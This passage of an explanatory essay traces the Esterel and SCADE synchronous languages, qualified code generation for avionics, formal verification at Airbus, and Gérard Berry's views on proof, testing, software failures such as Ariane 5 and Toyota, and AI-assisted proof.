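`last 'o` is the value of `o` in the previous instant, initially 0. The output rises by 2 each instant to 12, then falls by 1 each instant to 0, and starts again. The keyword `until` marks a weak transition, so the program computes `o` first and then selects the next state. With the strong form, `unless`, it would have to select the state before computing `o`. But the choice of state depends on `o`, and `o` depends on the state, so the compiler would report a causality error.

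To catch such errors, the Scade 6 compiler checks that it can order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, instead of adopting Esterel's constructive semantics. It therefore rejects even the harmless loops that Esterel V5 accepts, but the check requires only the program text and no exploration of the states.

### What Airbus could prove

SCADE includes a model checker, a tool that searches for violations of a property. It uses an engine that Prover Technology and Esterel Technologies (2002) agreed to build into both of the latter's products. As in Esterel, engineers write the property as an observer, and may add another observer for assumptions about the inputs. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, by Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, describes Airbus's trial of the model checker.

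Their main case was the A380's ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. The spoilers must not extend in flight. Airbus's tests of the model missed a flaw in one version of the design. Engineers found it only later, in laboratory tests with real equipment. The researchers wanted to know whether the model checker would have found the flaw sooner.

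It did, and it found a second form of the same flaw. A latch in the design depended on a reset condition that could stay false or true for too long after particular combinations of pilot actions and unusual flight paths. The failing sequences were 50 to 160 cycles long. The early tests had missed them because they did not include such flight paths.

Proving the corrected design was harder. The first attempts never finished, because timers multiplied the number of cases. The researchers had to supply intermediate facts, prove each one separately, and use them in the main proof. The analysis took about 48 hours on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. It covered a few diagrams from the full design and assumed a single computer, no resets and no sensor faults, so it did not show that the spoilers would stay down if a sensor failed.

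Earlier trials had shown the method's limits. Airbus tried twelve analyses on an A340 flight control computer, and the checker completed eight, including one that covered 100 diagrams running at four rates. Three of the four failures involved complex numerical calculation, and the other involved several computers with separate clocks.

A later trial used 135 detailed requirements from the A400M military transport. Formal analysis was no better at finding errors than ordinary model testing and took two to three times as long. Bochot and colleagues suspect that detailed requirements are so close to the design that writing them as observers largely repeats the design. The spoiler property, by contrast, was a short statement about safety that the designers had not simply copied into the diagrams.

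These results are much more modest than Esterel Technologies' marketing. When it bought SCADE, the company described its market as tools for "totally safe embedded software". Airbus's engineers found proof worthwhile for high-level safety rules that involved mostly yes/no logic, and they kept using simulators, laboratory rigs and flight tests.

### What the qualified code generator is allowed to replace

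A proof about a SCADE model is of little use if the code in the aircraft behaves differently. Verilog therefore introduced KCG, a qualified code generator, in 1999. KCG translates SCADE models into C and, in later versions, Ada.

Certification authorities judge airborne software by the DO-178C standard, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. Its five levels, as Wiels describes them, run from E, for software with no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At level A, developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a requirement. They must review and test the code, with independent people doing much of the checking, and then check that the tests were adequate.

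One rule concerns decisions such as `if A and B`. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: both true, only A false, and only B false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests, and a flight control system contains thousands of decisions. Without a qualified generator, developers must do this work on the generated C as if somebody had written it by hand. KCG removes part of it:

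| Question | What developers do when they use KCG |
|---|---|
| Does the C code match the model? | They rely on the qualification and skip this check. |
| Are the requirements right, and does the model meet them? | They still review, simulate and test the model, and may prove some properties. |
| Is the hand-written code correct? | They still check it in full. Airbus does this for its library of basic operators, which it writes in C or assembly for speed. |
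| Does the machine code match the C? | They still have to check what the C compiler produced. |
| Does the program run fast enough and work with the equipment? | They still measure or analyse its timing, and test it on the real computer and in flight. |

To earn this trust, KCG's developers had to show how they had built the compiler. They wrote formal rules for which programs it accepts and how it transforms them. One team implemented the rules, and an independent team used them to test the result. The developers also had to persuade the authorities to accept OCaml, a functional language then unusual in certified tools, by arguing that OCaml code stays close to formal rules. Colaço and colleagues describe a compiler of about 50,000 lines, with about 100 pages of rules for its checks and more than 1,000 pages of detailed design. They count about a hundred level A avionics systems built with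 SCADE and KCG.

The savings are less certain, because the figures come from SCADE's seller, Esterel Technologies. As its chief scientist, Berry reported in slides that the helicopter maker Eurocopter generated 90% of its autopilot code with SCADE, halved its development time and could complete a modification in under 48 hours. He did not describe in the slides how anyone measured the halving or what else changed between projects. Skipping a whole class of checks plausibly saves money, but these figures can't show how much.

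### A trusted process and a proved compiler

Qualification is evidence about KCG's development process, not a mathematical proof that every translation is correct. Colaço, Mendler and colleagues warn against confusing the two in *A Constructive State-based Semantics and Interpreter for a Synchronous Data-flow Language*. In their terms, the standard imposes an obligation of means, from specification to verification, whereas a proof imposes an obligation of result.

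CompCert, a compiler for C, and Vélus, a compiler for Lustre, offer the second kind of evidence. Their developers used Coq, the proof assistant in which Rieg and Berry checked Esterel's semantics. Vélus's developers proved that whenever compilation succeeds, the assembly code is equivalent to the source program. This theorem covers every model that Vélus compiles, whereas KCG's testers can try only the models they think of. The proof at first covered only the data-flow core, without the restart construct, but researchers later extended it to state machines and other constructs like Scade's.

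A theorem of this kind still relies on the formal definitions of the source language and the processor, which could be wrong. It also does not automatically satisfy a certification authority, whose standards require documents, reviews and tests. KCG had the evidence that an aircraft maker needed under the rules in the 2000s, while Vélus has stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether the translation is correct.

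Qualification also makes KCG hard to change, because even the smallest change must go through certification again. Partly for this reason, the 2023 paper by Colaço, Mendler and their co-authors includes an interpreter, which runs models without compiling them. It represents each expression as a current state and a function that returns the output and the next state. When an instant contains a causality error, the interpreter returns a special value instead of an output. Developers can run the same model in the interpreter and through the compiler, and any difference in the results indicates a mistake in one of them. They can also try new constructs or run unfinished models without changing KCG. The interpreter's source code is public.

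### Why the hardware branch closed

Esterel Technologies also sold Esterel to chip makers. They seemed a natural market because, as Bantégnie told a Paris seminar in 2002, verification and correction accounted for more than two-thirds of the cost of developing a chip. An early project with Texas Instruments had gone well. Benveniste and colleagues report that the usual tests exercised only about 30% of the possible states of the components studied. After engineers rewrote those components in Esterel, algorithms based on binary decision diagrams produced tests that reached every state.

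Berry and Michael Kishinevsky of Intel designed a new version for this market, Esterel V7, which could describe a chip's data paths as well as its control logic. It later gained support for circuits with several clocks. By Berry's account, it went into production use from 2006 to 2008 at Texas Instruments for memory controllers and video data transfers, and at STMicroelectronics for a network inside a chip. Esterel Technologies was also working on an IEEE standard for the language.

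The hardware business stopped in 2009, which Berry links to the banking crisis in his slides. That August, Synfora (2009), a Californian maker of chip-design tools, announced that it had bought Esterel Studio, which three of the ten largest semiconductor companies were using. The language then disappeared from public view. Colaço and his co-authors regret that even its reference manual is no longer publicly available.

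The crisis can't be the whole explanation, because Berry also says that SCADE established itself in its market between 2009 and 2012. His slides suggest another reason. Chip makers asked why they needed a new language and where they would find engineers who already knew it. The company had to tell them that design would take longer but they would recover the time in verification. Berry compares cautious customers to patients who will buy medicine only if they already know they are ill. SCADE was easier to sell because control engineers could keep drawing block diagrams, and because certification rules already obliged them to pay for the checks that KCG removed, whereas no authority required such checks for a video controller.

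### SCADE and Esterel since 2012

The American simulation company Ansys bought Esterel Technologies in 2012 and later released Scade One, a new environment whose language, Swan, builds on Scade 6. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, then completed its purchase of Ansys in July 2025 for about $35 billion. Berry lists Synopsys among the companies that had experimented with Esterel V5. SCADE's users still come mainly from aviation and nuclear power, the industries that first wanted it, along with railways and some car makers.

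Esterel itself continues mainly in research. Berry and Manuel Serrano, of the French research institute Inria, built HipHop.js, which adds Esterel's statements to JavaScript, the language of web pages. A login page, for example, might send a password to a server, drop the request if the user starts again, and log the user out after a period of inactivity. Programmers using plain JavaScript have to scatter this code over many small functions that respond to separate events, but in HipHop.js they can write it as a short sequence of waits and preemptions, much like ABRO.

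A web server may take any length of time to answer, so the synchronous hypothesis cannot cover the request. A HipHop.js program starts the request with a special asynchronous statement and continues reacting to the user. The answer arrives as a signal in a later instant. If the user starts again before then, preemption ends the statement and the program ignores the late answer.

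## What Berry concluded about trusting software, from 1996 to now

Berry treated programs as mathematical objects for years before he worked on Esterel. He told Schafer that he found his line of research in 1973 and spent eight years on one problem in the lambda calculus. The logician Dana Scott had given each program a meaning as a mathematical function, but Gordon Plotkin showed that Scott's functions didn't quite match what machines do. The standard example is "parallel or", which returns true as soon as either input is true, even if the other never arrives. An ordinary sequential program has to wait for one input first, and it gets stuck if that input never arrives.

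Berry's stable functions exclude parallel or. In a stable function, each piece of output depends on one smallest piece of input. When both inputs to parallel or are true, either alone would have been enough to make the output true, so there is no single smallest piece.

Berry recalls in Meyer, Berry and colleagues' *La programmation* (2025) that French researchers did so much theory partly because they couldn't get the computers they wanted. So he already believed before Esterel that one can define a program's meaning exactly and reason from it, and Esterel let him test that belief on aircraft and circuits. Its constructive semantics, in which signals start out unknown, also relies on reasoning from incomplete information.

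### A machine that only obeys

In October 1996, four months after the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost, Berry gave a lecture on bugs to a management seminar in Paris. In *Logiciels* (Berry, 1996), he asks the audience to imagine describing every detail of how a company works to people who are completely stupid and completely obedient. Real employees notice a senseless instruction and work around it, but a computer executes it. Mechanical parts have tolerances, so a slightly wrong size may do no harm, whereas two extra characters in a program can completely change what the program does.

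Berry rejected the claim, common in industry, that a piece of software was "96% reliable". Engineers can estimate when physical parts will wear out, but software does not wear out, so any error in it has been there from the start. In *Où va l'informatique ?*, Berry (2019) describes reviewing emergency shutdown software for nuclear power plants. The scientific council asked him for the probability that a bug remained, and he answered that it was one if there was a bug and zero if there was not. When the council objected, he asked for the probability that Pythagoras's theorem was true, because he considered a program to be a theorem, not a machine.

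Berry was right to distrust the percentage, but his answer is too simple, because the question he was asked does have a meaning. If one input in a million triggers a bug, and the inputs arrive in known proportions, the program fails at a predictable rate. Low rates are hard to measure, however. To be 95% confident that software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to test it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those they had tested.

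### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 had two identical navigation units, which reported the rocket's orientation to its main computer. In the 1996 lecture, Berry explains the accident as a chain of reasonable-looking decisions:

1. The units' software came from Ariane 4. It included a routine that let engineers resume an interrupted countdown without a slow realignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the routine, but engineers kept it on the principle that one does not change software that works.
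2. The routine went on running after lift-off, because engineers thought it simpler and safer to leave it on than to stop it.
3. The routine converted a number that depended on horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight the number became too large.
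4. Programmers had protected some conversions against this kind of overflow, but not this one. The unit reported an error and shut down.
5. The other unit was running the same software on almost the same data, so it failed in the same way within a fraction of a second.

The official board of inquiry's report differs from Berry's account in two details, neither of which affects his argument. The original number had 64 bits, not 32 as he says. Berry also says only that the main computer lost its navigation data, but it interpreted a failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

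Berry blames a rule that space engineers had borrowed from mechanics: a failure is not serious if the system detects it, because a backup can take over. The rule works for parts that wear out at different times, but a copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. Berry says a hundred rockets would all have exploded at the same point. Engineers can write two different programs instead, but they must then decide which one to trust when the two disagree (Berry had seen systems that simply took the one on the left), and writing both costs twice as much.

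The French space agency had commissioned a check of this code for errors such as overflow, but according to Berry, it covered everything except the line that failed. A mathematical proof might not have saved the rocket either. Engineers could have correctly proved that the number always fits at the speeds Ariane 4 could reach, but the proof would have helped only if someone had noticed that this assumption about speed no longer held for Ariane 5.

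### What mathematics can check

A listener in 1996 concluded that verifying software was hopeless. Berry replied that verifying complex software was hopeless for people, but not for mathematics. His own group ran an automatic verifier after every change to an Esterel program to check that its critical behaviour had not changed.

He limited the claim to fairly precise domains. Communication protocols were the easiest, because engineers can say exactly what a protocol should do. He thought Ariane's task was also quite simple to define, but a large business system's was not. He contrasted the rocket's software with AltaVista, an early web search engine. AltaVista was more complicated, but its makers could let the public find the errors because a bad search result did little harm.

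Berry made the claim more precise in his courses at the Collège de France. In *A la chasse aux bugs*, Berry (2008) defines verification as making sure that a program does what it should and doesn't do what it shouldn't. In his definition, this is always relative to a stated criterion and to assumptions about the environment, for example that a lift going from the first floor to the third passes the second.

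Berry's definition of sorting shows that whether a program is correct depends on the criterion used to check it. The result must be in increasing order and contain the same items as the original list. If a programmer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list counts as correct, and a proof tool will confirm it.

The 2008 course also covers Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Berry's example is a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if it finds one, so a tool that could always predict stopping would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists. Automatic verification therefore works best on restricted kinds of program, such as Esterel programs without data, which have finitely many states.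 Berry argued that programming should adapt to verification rather than the reverse, much as bridge design has to respect the strength of materials.

Berry (2015), in *Prouver les programmes*, builds on computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing is a good way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Berry's best evidence came from Csmith, a tool that generated a million random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They found several hundred bugs, and Berry reports that only CompCert, the compiler proved correct in Coq, passed. But Csmith had exposed errors in an earlier version of CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover.

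Berry saw a role for both proof and testing. In 2008 he called testing indispensable and still dominant, and in 2015 he said that the right balance between the two depends on how critical the software is. In 2019 he said that the software of two automatic Paris metro lines never needed testing because engineers had verified it mathematically, which is a stronger claim than he made in his courses. On line 14, proof replaced the tests of individual software components, but engineers still tested the complete system.

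### The specification gap

A proof compares a program with a specification, so it can't show that the specification is wrong. Berry's 2015 course lists some ways specifications go wrong. For example, a document might say on page 12 that X is a positive integer and explain on page 33 what to do if X is negative. He had also seen a specification for nuclear safety equipment that required the software to "react accordingly" if many alarms arrived close together. No one can prove that a program meets that requirement, because it doesn't define the right reaction.

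A tool can find a contradiction once someone has written the specification in a formal language. A specification that is clear and consistent but wrong is much harder to detect. The last item on Berry's list of things to verify was whether the system's action meets the actual need, and he put a question mark after it.

For example, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In *Le logiciel, sa construction et ses bugs*, Berry (2023) attributes the crashes to a fault in the design of the whole system, not a software bug. If the design specifies that the software relies on one sensor, code that does so is correct, and engineers could prove it. To expose the fault, they would have had to try to prove a different property, such as that no single sensor failure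 can make the system push the nose down in normal flight. Airbus's spoiler proof was also limited to the property that engineers chose to check.

### The dispute over Toyota

Berry considers aviation unusually careful and often contrasts it with the car industry, which has no comparable certification of its software. His main example is Toyota. In the 2023 talk, he says a defect in its engine control software made cars accelerate out of control, killed 89 people and cost the company more than $2.5 billion in fines.

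Berry's evidence comes from Michael Barr, a software expert he quotes at length in *Le développement du logiciel* (2022). Barr was a witness for people suing Toyota, though Berry describes him as an expert for the American justice system. He testified that some of Toyota's code was too complex to test, that repairing it was likely to introduce new bugs, and that the safety design was "a house of cards". A fault could disable many of the safeguards just as the driver lost control of the throttle.

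American investigators reached a different conclusion. The 89 deaths had been alleged in complaints to the road safety regulator by May 2010, but nobody had traced them to software. NASA engineers examined the electronics for the regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. The regulator blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck. But NASA also warned, as Dijkstra had about testing, that failing to find a fault did not prove there was none.

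In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard Barr's evidence and held Toyota liable for a fatal crash. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. In 2014 it paid a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public about the mats and pedals, not about software. Barr's testimony is good evidence that the code was badly built and could fail dangerously. It supports Berry's call for certification but doesn't show that software killed 89 people.

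### Why Berry would not make proof compulsory

After the 2023 talk, someone asked whether the law should require formal proof for all software, given how much of daily life depends on it. Berry said this was impossible because proving a program takes more skill than writing one, few people can do it, and programmers produce millions of new lines of code all the time.

In 2019 Berry called for tighter security requirements and complained that nobody had to certify the roughly hundred million lines of code in a modern car. But catching many bugs takes much less than a formal proof. He gives the example of a finance company whose program started in maintenance mode every Wednesday. At start-up, the system wrote the name of the day into a space reserved for eight characters. "Wednesday" has nine, so the "y" went into the next place in memory, where it meant that the operator wanted maintenance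 mode.

A simple check on the length would have prevented this, and newer languages such as Rust are designed to rule out such memory errors. Attackers exploit the same kind of error to take over computers. Berry advised including the checks from the beginning, since adding them to a finished program is about ten times harder.

### What Berry has said about AI

In the 1996 lecture, Berry said some people hoped AI would soon replace the stupid, obedient computer with something more intelligent. He replied that the science was not keeping up and that AI researchers had had to scale back their claims. That reply is now outdated, but his worry about obedient computers lasted longer. In *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?*, a transcript from the French free-software association April, a presenter quotes him as saying that computers are dangerous because they are completely stupid,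 not because they might become conscious.

By 2019 Berry was impressed by what AI could do. In *Où va l'informatique ?*, he said that machine translation worked extraordinarily well, though linguists had thought it impossible, and that software could detect melanoma from a phone photograph better than a doctor. When a listener doubted that driverless cars could anticipate danger as people do, Berry replied that people were poor drivers and that it was rash to call anything impossible. He expected the main difficulty to be the period when driverless and ordinary cars shared the road. He also pointed out that a program learning the game of Go can lose and play again, which is not possible in life.

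Berry still thought that AI was far from real intelligence and that scientists had only a vague idea of why deep learning worked, but he did not see this as a reason to stop. In *Compléments et réponses aux questions* (2019), he observes that engineers built engines, electrical machines and ordinary programs long before they had good theories of them. He adds that SAT solvers, which determine whether a huge logical formula can be true, are no better understood than deep learning, although verification depends on them.

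That comparison leaves out a difference that matters for trust. When a SAT solver finds values that make a formula true, a simple program can substitute them and check the result, so nobody has to understand how the solver found them. A neural network's judgement that a photograph shows a melanoma usually can't be checked this way.

Berry has published few remarks on AI, and the most detailed predate today's chatbots. His 2017 book, *L'Hyperpuissance de l'informatique*, explains computing as a whole to general readers. At the final colloquium of his chair, in April 2019, Olivier Grisel gave a talk on whether we can trust deep learning algorithms, according to the Collège de France's *Algorithmes, machines et langages* page. In the 2025 session on programming, Berry spoke about theory and the history of Esterel but did not discuss AI.

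### Why a learned model is hard to prove correct

A trained neural network is also a program, and its calculations are as well defined as those of an Esterel controller, but it usually lacks a complete statement of what it should do. In the Esterel example, engineers could write that modes M1 and M2 must never be on together. To specify a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, they would need a formula that says which of all possible grids of pixels show a pedestrian, and with such a formula they would hardly need the network. They train it on labelled examples instead, which don't determine the right answer for any other image.

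Engineers can still prove narrower statements, for instance that slightly brightening a certain image will not change the network's answer, though that answer may be wrong. They can also prove properties of the system around the network. Suppose a learned controller runs the pumps that fill a water tank, and a small conventional program shuts them off when the level gets too high. Engineers can prove that the tank never overflows, whatever the controller does, assuming the level sensor works and the pumps stop in time.

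### AI that helps to write proofs

Berry's main argument against compulsory proof was that there were too few experts. AI has weakened that argument, because AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a proof assistant such as Coq can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

Proving programs involves similar work. Berry's courses use a C program that calculates n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its core is

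```
int r = 1;
for (int i = 2; i <= n; i++)
  r = r * i;
```

To prove the program correct for n ≥ 1, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is r = (i − 1)!. It is true at the start, when i is 2 and r is 1. Each pass multiplies r by i and then adds 1 to i, so the invariant stays true. When the loop ends, i is n + 1, so r is n!.

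Invariants for real programs are much harder to find, and experts usually work them out by hand. The researchers who proved the A380 spoiler design similarly had to supply intermediate facts. A language model can suggest many candidate invariants, and a proof tool can discard the bad ones.

That is one of the aims of FRAIME, a project of Inria and Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre. Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) describes a four-year programme that began in September 2025. Mitsubishi Electric is contributing €2 million, which pays for four doctoral students, two engineers and four postdoctoral researchers. They work with five Inria teams on four themes:

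| Theme | What the researchers want to do |
|---|---|
| Factory automation | Use language models to turn a designer's intention into a specification and then a program, with formal methods to provide guarantees |
| C programs | Use language models to find invariants, and reinforcement learning to find livelocks, in which a program keeps running but makes no progress |
| Robots and slow processes such as water treatment | Prove some properties of controllers that learn |
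| Rocq, the new name of Coq | Use AI to maintain old proofs and adapt them, for example from the natural numbers to all integers |

Most of the work is to become open-source additions to the proof tools Rocq and Why3. As of October 2026, Inria was describing plans rather than results.

If such tools succeed, a shortage of people who can write proofs will no longer be a strong reason to leave critical software unproved. The volume of code may remain a problem, since AI also writes programs. Specifications will remain a problem too, because mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove, but the buyers of a hospital system seldom do.

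The factorial program has a gap of this kind. The proof above treats r as a whole number of any size, but a C `int` usually has 32 bits, and 13! is too large to fit. On most computers the program gives wrong results from n = 13 on, because of the same kind of overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. A proof tool will find the error if the specification includes the 32-bit limit. A language model could draft that specification too, but an engineer would still have to read it and notice if the limit was missing.
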